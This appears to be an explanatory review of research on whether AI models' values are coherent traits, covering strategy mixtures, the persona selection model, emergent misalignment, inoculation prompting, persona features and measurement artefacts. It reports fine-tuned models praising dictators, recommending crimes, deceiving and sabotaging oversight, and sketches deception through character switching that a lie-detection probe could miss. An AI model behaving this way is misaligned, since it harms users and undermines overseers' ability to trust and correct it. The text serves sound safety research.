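Wurgaft and colleagues use a theory to explain why a network would learn the general solution at all if memorizing gives better predictions on its training data. They fitted the theory to networks estimating the mix of balls in an urn. It has two predictors, a memorizing one that allows for only the D urns in the training data and a generalizing one that allows for any urn of the same kind.

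The theory treats training as if it were a Bayesian comparison between these two predictors. The evidence comes from loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. Let ΔL be the generalizing predictor's average loss minus the memorizing predictor's. An ideal learner would gain ΔL of evidence for memorizing from each sequence it saw. Real networks gain less from each additional step, so the theory replaces the number of training steps, N, with N raised to a power less than one.

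Complexity has the opposite effect, because networks tend to find simple solutions first. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor a starting probability of 2 to the power −K^β, where K is the predictor's complexity in bits and β is a constant that sets how much complexity counts. They estimate K by compressing the predictor's code together with any data it needs. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all the urns, so its complexity grows with D. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each colour and adds one to every count, however many urns there are.

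Adding the evidence to the starting preference gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

ΔK stands for the difference in complexity, (K_M^β − K_G^β) · ln 2, where M is the memorizing predictor and G the generalizing one. The constants α, β and γ are the three free parameters. The memorizing predictor's weight is then

w_M = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

and the generalizing predictor has the rest.

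As an invented example, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02 and ΔK = 4. Suppose half the balls drawn so far are red, so the generalizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives it 0.7, based on the best-fitting urns in the training data.

| Training steps (N) | √N · ΔL | η | Weight of memorizing | Network's probability for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
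| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The two predictors and the input are the same in the first and last rows. The winner changes because, with more training data, the evidence for the more complex predictor outweighs the penalty for its complexity.

More data from the same urns moves a model toward the crossover, but adding urns delays it. If extra urns raise ΔK from 4 to 8, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. Extra urns also cover the possibilities more densely, so the two predictions become more similar and ΔL shrinks. If ΔL also halves to 0.01, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues found this disproportionate growth in real networks, and the networks trained on the most urns took even longer to switch than the theory predicted.

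The theory closely matched the networks' behavior across three kinds of task. For linear regression, where networks infer a hidden linear relationship from examples, it explained on average 97% of the variance in their predictions. In a classification task, its answers matched the networks' 92% of the time. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate that Park's method would have needed more than 900 fitted weights for some of the maps that they describe with three constants. The theory also forecast behavior under training conditions outside the fitted ones, which Park's method can't do. However, they tested these forecasts on sequences from familiar tasks, so the theory hasn't yet been shown to work on new tasks, as Park's weights have.

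The theory also explains why a larger model doesn't necessarily generalize better. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalized less, and so memorized more. In Park's experiment, with the same estimated amount of computing, a network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains rather than 64 before pair inference appeared.

In this theory, a strategy's weight depends on training but not on the input. The input affects the answer only within each predictor, for example by making one urn more plausible than another. Park's results on input length and the consistent miss on new chains suggest that the weights in real networks can also vary with the input.

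### A race, or a single path?

Gibson and colleagues emphasize speed more. Suppose two circuits contribute to a network's output in proportion to their weights. Training increases the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also changes each circuit's parameters in proportion to its weight, so the circuit that is behind improves more slowly and falls further behind. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

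Gibson and colleagues tested this near the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, at about 94 chains. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, some formed the pair inference circuit early and others didn't form it at all in 50,000 steps. When the researchers slowed the learning of that circuit alone, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading, the boundary rose tenfold. Slowing one circuit doesn't change either predictor's loss or code length, so Wurgaft's formula could match the doubling only with different constants. Complexity may still explain why some circuits normally form more slowly than others.

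The accounts also differ on whether memorizing must eventually replace the general solution. In the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, networks drift towards memorizing even with many urns, though the time this takes can become practically endless. Gibson and colleagues suggest a second boundary, beyond which the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains and so keeps the general solution indefinitely. These accounts are hard to tell apart in experiments because a very slow drift looks much like no drift.

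*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) disputes that there are two competing strategies. It argues that training always pushes a network towards the memorizing solution. On the way, the network computes a simplified version of that solution that keeps only the lower-order terms, much as the first few terms of a series roughly approximate a curve. This simplified version happens to be close to the generalizing solution. On this account, a network that generalizes and then memorizes is first underfitting its data and then fitting it more closely, rather than switching strategies. The paper reports that transformers implement the same simplified solution.

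If that is right, the weights in a mixture measure how far a network has moved along one path. We could still use them to predict its behaviour, but there would be no separate generalizing strategy to protect or remove. Gibson's circuits are evidence against applying this account to Markov chains, because the second layer works quite differently in pair inference and pair retrieval. The account remains a serious alternative for tasks where nobody has found such a difference.

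### Strategies that help each other

Singh and colleagues found that a strategy can appear faster when it has a rival, which competition doesn't explain. This happened in the network whose two strategies shared a second layer. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same class as one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find the matching character in the input and copy its label, or recall the label from training and use the input only to narrow the choice to two.

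Swapping the two labels in the input showed which strategy dominated, because copying then gives the swapped label while recall gives the original. The switch from copying to recall was gradual, with both strategies present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

Singh and colleagues then trained a network on data where labels changed from one input to the next, so that only copying could work. The network made little progress for a long time, even without a competing strategy. When they gave it a second layer from a fully trained network that relied on recall, it learned to copy quickly. That layer might have kept traces of an earlier period of copying, so they repeated the experiment with layers from a network whose data allowed only recall. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped. Earlier and later layers did not, presumably because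 the earlier ones were unfinished and the later ones had become too specialized.

They summarized the relationship in a simple loss function:

loss = (copying error + μ) × (recall error) + α · (overlap)

Copying error depends on three components, a, b and c, and recall error depends on d, b and c. The shared components b and c represent the second layer, so progress on either strategy helps the other. The overlap term penalizes having both a and d, because the first layer can't fully support both strategies. The constant μ puts copying at a disadvantage. Copying has the smaller separate component and forms first, but recall wins in the long run if μ is above zero.

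The model implies that copying should last if the characters are easier to match. In the original data, the matching characters were different drawings of the same class. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing both times, copying persisted. The change also worked in a 12-layer network. They preserved a desirable strategy by changing the training data, without finding or deleting the competing one.

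### From algorithms to values

To extend Park's conclusions to a value such as honesty, one has to decide what plays the part of a chain, of retrieval and of inference. The most natural choices are these:

| In the Markov-chain task | For honesty |
|---|---|
| A chain | A kind of situation, such as homework help or a sales call |
| Number of training chains | How many kinds of situation post-training covers |
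| Retrieval | Behaving as training rewarded in the most similar situation |
| Inference | Picking up from the conversation how truthful to be |
| Error on new chains | Dishonesty in kinds of situation absent from post-training |

With these choices, the experiments suggest that long post-training on a narrow range of situations could keep improving honesty in those situations while reducing it in others. The model's strategy could also change while its score on a standard test stays steady.

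The analogy fits worst in the row for inference. Inference is the desirable strategy in the Markov-chain task because the input shows how the chain behaves, and continuing in the same way is correct. But a model that took its standard of honesty from the conversation would lie when the conversation was full of lies. Retrieving honest habits from training might be much safer. People usually want an honest model to apply a principle, such as not asserting what it believes to be false, in unfamiliar situations and whatever the conversation looks like, and none of the four algorithms resembles that.

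Assistants are also trained differently. The evidence term in Wurgaft's formula comes from how well each predictor forecasts the training data. Post-training often reinforces the responses that people prefer, and the formula doesn't cover how such feedback would shift the weights. The complexity term assumes that the network starts untrained, but an assistant has already learned many behaviours in pretraining. Its "simplest" strategy may be whichever one pretraining has made easy, regardless of how long its code would be.

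Even for Markov chains, the evidence for mixtures comes only from small networks. Park and colleagues gave digit sequences from random chains to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models' error was between that of single-token and pair inference, and the larger models did better. But the researchers measured only the error and did not fit weights for the two algorithms, so they didn't show that these models blend them. Bigelow and colleagues have since applied a related Bayesian model to how large models adopt personas, which is closer to values but still doesn't compare honesty across training situations.

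A direct test could copy Park's design. Researchers would post-train copies of one model to be honest in 4, 16, 64 or more kinds of situation, saving checkpoints. Beforehand, they would write down what a model would answer if it followed the nearest situation in its training and if it followed the example of the conversation. They would then use familiar situations to fit the weight of each strategy, and forecast honesty in new ones. If honesty is one trait, it should improve in both familiar and new situations. If Park's pattern carries over, for some intermediate number of training situations, honesty in new ones should rise at first and later fall, while honesty in familiar ones keeps improving.

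## The case that models select among whole characters

Park's networks learned from one artificial task, so their strategies were rules for that task. A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people. According to the persona selection model, whole characters, each with many traits, compete to produce its answers. If training shifts weight from a helpful character to a malicious one, honesty and harmlessness should therefore fall together, even if the training concerned only one of them.

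### An author and its characters

According to Marks and colleagues, a network learns many personas in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and the Assistant can draw on them. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story. On this comparison, we can discuss what the Assistant wants without supposing that the network wants it too, just as a reader can discuss what Hamlet wants without supposing the same of Shakespeare.

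The idea predates its name. In 2022 a writer known as janus argued that a network trained to predict text is a simulator, and that it differs from the characters it produces in the way the laws of physics differ from the objects that obey them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play. Marks and colleagues cite both and don't claim that the idea is original. They add evidence from later experiments, in many of which researchers trained a finished assistant further and recorded how its behaviour changed.

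To predict such a change, they take a training example with input x and output y, and ask what sort of character would produce y in response to x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this treats training as a Bayesian update about who is speaking:

odds of malicious to helpful, after = odds before × p(y | x, malicious) / p(y | x, helpful)

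Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of 1% and a helpful one with 99%. When asked for ordinary web code, the malicious character inserts a security hole half the time and the helpful one does so 1% of the time. One training example with a security hole then raises the malicious character's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might comply equally often, in which case the weight would stay at 1%.

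Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong. An ideal learner with these numbers would be almost certain after four examples, but real models see thousands of examples and may still give mostly ordinary answers.

*R²A* (2026) writes the persona selection model as a mixture of characters, and adds that selecting a character and acting as it need not be separate modules in the network. The formula is the same as the one for competing strategies, except that a single set of mixture weights must apply to every value. This restriction is meaningful only if the characters are stable. *Where is the Mind?* therefore reserves the word "persona" for a profile that is recognizable across contexts, which would exclude many roles that a model can play.

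### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence for the view comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples. The models gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

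The persona selection model explains both results. Someone who plants security holes in a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is probably a teacher. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result that doesn't involve malice. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

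Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which only scores a model's answers and gives it no bad answers to copy. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it.

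A sceptic can object that this theory explains results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have accounted for the fine-tuned models staying harmless. The formula addresses part of this objection. The weight on a malicious character depends on how much more often that character would write such code than other characters would, so it can grow even if malice remains the less likely explanation. But the theory doesn't give this ratio, so it predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

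*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tries to measure what the data imply before any fine-tuning. It passed 20 datasets, covering four domains at five levels of wrongness, through a Qwen model and recorded the activations along persona directions. Within each domain, the data moved further along the dishonesty direction as they became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, the dishonesty reading hardly predicted which ones produced misaligned models (correlation 0.05), while a reading for machiavellianism predicted this much better (0.78).

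### Why requesting bad behaviour can prevent it

Betley's security course suggested a practical method called inoculation prompting, in which developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from examples of cheating on tasks. It also worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had made models misaligned despite containing nothing harmful. A placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but no flaw did not help.

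Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play. Praising a child for playing a bully teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully. The comparison fits the security course better than it fits Tan's instruction, which tells the model to expect a malicious speaker rather than making the insecure code innocent. Tan and colleagues suggest that the bad answers are then less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

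The mixture formula covers both cases. Suppose training adjusts the scores behind the weights by the usual gradient method. The push towards the malicious character is then r − w, where w is its weight given the prompt and r is its weight once the answer is also taken into account. With the invented numbers from before, and an evil instruction that raises w to 0.95, the results are:

| Training prompt | w | r | Push towards malicious |
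|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding request | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| The same, with the evil instruction | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Request for insecure code | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation. We would expect this from the middle row.

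The components in this calculation need not be characters, and inoculation also works on single habits. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in capitalized Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. So the success of inoculation is only weak evidence that models select among whole characters. The result with unpopular tastes is stronger evidence, because an instruction about malice blocked a harmful effect of training on harmless data.

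Another of Tan's results causes trouble for a strict persona view. The inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour that they had learned, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction. If writing such code came only from a malicious character, it should have disappeared along with the broad misalignment. The models seem to have learned the habit separately from the character. (The broad misalignment may not have gone entirely, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some harmless instructions still bring it out in inoculated models.)

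### Looking for the characters inside

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They trained it on text similar to pretraining data. Among its 2.1 million features, they identified those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with the 1,000 most promising. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

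Misalignment was also easy to reverse. A model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after training on about 120 examples of secure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. This quick recovery is easier to explain if the Assistant character was still available than if fine-tuning had overwritten it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four openly released models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors very early in pretraining. Both results suggest that the material for bad characters exists before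 post-training, though a feature for villainous talk doesn't necessarily represent a whole character.

### Removing a persona subspace

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a structure causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open, post-trained model. The experiment ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations over the response therefore came from the description of the speaker.

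Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports. In each, the differences lay mostly within a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The four subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones. They were also largely distinct from subspaces for writing style and topic. Nadaf fixed the shared part before intervening on it in two ways.

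| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the model without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none |

The 45.4% came from the strongest dose in the planned range, where nearly all the answers were still coherent. Together, the two interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. A structure that was present before the bad training was enough to produce broad misalignment, and the misalignment did not form without it.

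But the removal also eliminated the bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, with the model's score for giving it in the trained domain falling from 0.902 to 0.000. This may be because giving reckless advice about, say, medicine is part of being a reckless character. Or the model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character, or become better behaved in every respect. Nadaf cannot separate these explanations, partly because the same judge's alignment scores determine both the broad and the narrow result.

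When Nadaf fine-tuned the model first and removed the subspace only while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. So the subspace seems necessary for the disposition to form, but once formed, the disposition may also act through other routes.

The experiment covers one model of one size. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the result of Betley's most important control did not reproduce. Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting reckless speakers with cautious ones, and recklessness is a single trait. A defender of the one-trait position could therefore say that Nadaf removed a trait that many situations share, not a character. Showing that a character is involved would require injecting recklessness and finding changes in traits that don't follow from it, such as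 vanity or a taste for flattery.

### When the characters blur

If fine-tuning only selects a different character, the network should still be able to play all the others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that this ability also deteriorates. For each of four model families, they tested the original, a version fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code. Each model answered a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people, such as a senior guide to Himalayan flora. It answered every item ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

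The characters' answers became more extreme and less repeatable after training on insecure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Repeatability, which Costa and Vicente measure as one divided by the typical spread of a character's answers to the same question, fell by 75% on average.

The secure-code control makes these results much less striking. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the share of extreme answers in GPT-4o to 48% and reduced repeatability by an average of 60% across the families, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. Still, repeatability fell further after insecure code in every family, by an average of 15 percentage points. Answers that varied mostly moved by a single point after secure code, but more often moved by two or more after insecure code. A standard test showed no detectable loss of general knowledge.

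The activations of one Qwen model changed in a similar way. Costa and Vicente gave it 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions carried the variation in its activations. At the last layer, the insecure version used 10.5% fewer effective directions than the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. This measure would not have changed if every character had become darker by the same amount.

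Costa and Vicente also asked the models the moral questions without assigning a role. Most of the insecure versions gave high ratings to every kind of moral concern, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters. So the default character after fine-tuning doesn't closely resemble the toxic characters they tested. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that selection and blurring can both occur, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to produce a smaller effect of the same kind. But if the characters themselves deteriorate, reweighting the original ones can't fully describe the result.

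### What lies beyond the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network would be a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it would be like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. They also consider characters who play other characters, and stories whose plot leads the Assistant to outcomes it didn't plan.

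The "router" view, which lies between the extremes, holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The model could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. It would then pursue engagement even though no character has that goal.

Deception could arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The training might make the better-informed character lie, or it might make the network switch to the character who doesn't know whenever a user asks about the Olympics. The user gets the same misleading answer either way, but in the second case no character has lied, so a lie-detection probe trained on dishonest characters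 could easily miss it.

They also describe an experiment in which the Assistant isn't speaking, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is continuing a user's unfinished message. The user would flip a coin to choose between two tasks. On heads, the model would calculate a dice probability, which it likes doing. On tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The model before post-training gave each side a probability of about 50%.

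A pure predictor would have no reason to favour heads, so the result counts against the idea that post-training only changes which character the network predicts. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything it writes. Marks and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. The same model changes the subject instead of continuing a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a dialogue. A defender of competing strategies could explain both results by a tendency to avoid harmful text, whoever the speaker is.

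The persona selection model can also become impossible to disprove. Some models fail at simple arithmetic, and some comply with a harmful request when it ends in a string of apparent nonsense. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits or bugs in the network's portrayal of the Assistant. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but if it covers every lapse in character, no behaviour could show that the Assistant's character was not in control.

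### Where the two views part

The two views differ on whether values must move together. Both allow weights to vary with the input and with training, so conversations that draw a model away from the Assistant, for example, fit either view.

Several experiments suggest that models select among whole characters. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that narrow harmful training also makes models dishonest, and that 1% of bad examples in an ordinary training set is enough. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model in which an invented word brings out unsafe behaviour. With the word in the system prompt, the model's scores for machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rose to near the top of the scale on a multiple-choice personality test. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, while extraversion and neuroticism rose. A change of character would produce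 this kind of pattern, in which unrelated traits shift together but in different directions.

In other results, values change separately. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it more often factually wrong, while a feature for sarcasm did increase errors. Factual errors aren't lies, and a malicious character may know the facts, so this is compatible with several distinct bad characters. Their experiment on cheating is harder to reconcile with a generally malicious character. A model that they trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. This could reflect a character who deceives but has no wish to harm anyone. But with enough such characters, the whole-character view could fit any combination of honesty and harmlessness,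 so researchers would have to specify the characters before running the test.

The views also differ on how bad behaviour should spread to new questions. If fine-tuning makes the Assistant malicious in general, a question's similarity to the training examples should matter little, as long as the question leaves room for malice. If fine-tuning instead strengthens a strategy learned from those examples, bad answers should become rarer as questions become less like them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this similarity in the models' activations before fine-tuning, using 822 questions that could have harmful answers and 12 combinations of model and dataset. The further a question was from the average training example, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

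Li and colleagues then instructed the original models to be evil, which should select a malicious character directly. Across four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. But the correlation was −0.66 in one instructed model and +0.69 in another, so the instruction didn't produce the same pattern in every model.

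A defender of the persona view can reply that the malicious character's weight is highest for questions that resemble the training data. This is consistent with the mixture formula, but it means giving up the claim that the Assistant's character has changed everywhere. Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half on average. If all that mattered was what the content implied about its author, the format should have made less difference.

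Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In the open model OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf reports that separately fine-tuned models shift in nearly the same direction, but those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and Li and colleagues would also expect them to agree. If all of these datasets selected the same malicious character, the direction from insecure code should have been similar to the one from medical advice.

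A more direct test would check whether a planted lie changes how the model responds to an unrelated harmful request. Researchers would write an honest or a dishonest answer into the model's previous turn, then make the request. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant lies in 5% of answers and does harm in 2%, while a malicious character lies in 80% and does harm in 90%. The malicious character starts with a weight of 0.25. For comparison, suppose that separate strategies produce lying and harm at the same overall rates as this mixture.

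| | Whole characters | Separate strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers overall | 24% | 24% |
| Harmful answers after a planted lie | 76% | 24% |
| Harmful answers after a planted honest answer | 8% | 24% |

Suppose researchers plant a lie in a model's earlier statements. On the persona view, the lie is evidence about which character is speaking, so it also changes how the model behaves in unrelated matters. If separate strategies produce lying and harm, the lie should lead mainly to more lies. The planted lie must be harmless, and the model must have already shown that it knows the truth, because otherwise the planted statement would be a mistake rather than a lie.

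## The case that measured values are artefacts of the test

Sceptics doubt the assumption, shared by the arguments so far, that a model's answers depend on what the questions are about. A model that tends to choose high numbers, or whichever option is labelled "B", will still get a score on a test of honesty or caution, and that score may look stable. If such habits produce most of the results, researchers who debate traits, strategies and characters are trying to explain a by-product of their own tests.

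### Separating a trait from an answering habit

Psychologists guard against answering habits by asking about a trait in both directions. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with the forward-keyed item "I worry about things" raises the score, and agreeing with the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool" lowers it. A worrier will agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

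In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff write each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The respondent's level of the trait is θ. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item, and ε is noise. If F and R are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, then

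θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

Two invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 5 show the difference:

| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Someone who picks high numbers | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both of them 4.2 for neuroticism.

If the members of a group differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, so the correlation ρ between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between members.

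Meyer and colleagues gave 56 post-trained models, 46 open and ten proprietary, a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Among 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory, agreement with items describing a trait correlated negatively with agreement with items describing its opposite (−0.69 to −0.82), so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences in scores. Among the models the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81), which puts the share of bias at 81–90%. Five models had given the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

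A second set of tests measured willingness to take risks, partly through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. If option B is always the riskier lottery, a model that tends to answer B will appear to seek risk. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers seemed most consistent where nearly all the items pointed in the same direction. On those tests, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent answers are across a test's items, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced tests it fell to about zero. Behavioural tasks therefore avoid the problem only if they are balanced too.

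The larger open models were only slightly less biased than the smaller ones. The proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average person.

Bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, not 81–90% of any one model's answers. If post-training had made every model equally agreeable, the models could differ only in bias, and bias would account for 100% of the differences however agreeable they were. But the estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint of the scale, which one would not expect of assistants trained to be agreeable and calm. A strong trait shared by all the models is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a moderate one is still possible.

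The bias was stable within a model across items of the same inventory. Some models favoured high numbers and others favoured low ones, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain it. "Choose a high number" meets the definition of a strategy, since it yields its own predictions, but it has no connection to the value that the test is supposed to measure.

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is with the models or the tests. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a language model, and a better instrument might find a stable profile. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) tried a different instrument, having ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including arousal, morality and gender association. They split the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low,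 each model's own reactions to particular words, and noise. The reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for gender association. A model's own reactions on one scale were also easier to predict from its reactions on the other scales than from other models' reactions.

So something stable and specific to each model remains after response bias is removed. It is unclear whether this matters, because Kriegmair and Wulff did not test whether the word ratings predict anything the models do.

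### When a model may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so response bias is less of a threat to their forced choices. But a model with no preference still had to pick an option. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. The model valued the lives equally when the scale included a neutral answer, but ranked the countries when it didn't. The rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life that Mazeika and colleagues reported might also result from the lack of a neutral option.

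Models often give neutral answers when they can. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the options "equal preference" and "depends" to questions about stated preferences, the 24 models tested chose one of the two in 48.2% to 100% of cases. In concrete scenarios, some small Mistral models took a neutral option almost every time, while Llama models usually still made a choice. So many neutral answers may leave too few real choices to build a ranking.

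Mazeika and colleagues can reply that a preference may be weak in one comparison and strong in another. In one of their examples, GPT-4o always answered "A" when a choice involved a certain sum of money, but its answer depended on the content when they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. This is a good defence of preferences between outcomes that differ greatly, but a weaker defence of fine distinctions, such as those between lives in different countries.

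However, a neutral answer isn't necessarily more genuine than a forced one, because post-training may have taught the model to give it. To decide which format to trust, researchers have to compare the answers from both with the model's behaviour.

### What models report and what they do

Self-reports have predicted behaviour poorly in such comparisons. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-control. They then tested the models on tasks that psychologists have linked to those traits, including a card game that involves risk and a test of whether a model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance.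 Instructing the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, which could explain why they do so in models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore added questions about the specific behaviour they were going to test. The Big Five item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" became "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." They tested 11 models, each under 27 combinations of temperature (which sets how random a model's output is), random seed and system prompt, with two variants of the questionnaire for each combination. They checked whether self-reports and behaviour rose and fell together within each model. They ran one version with the questionnaire and task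 in the same conversation and another with them in separate conversations.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one version and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
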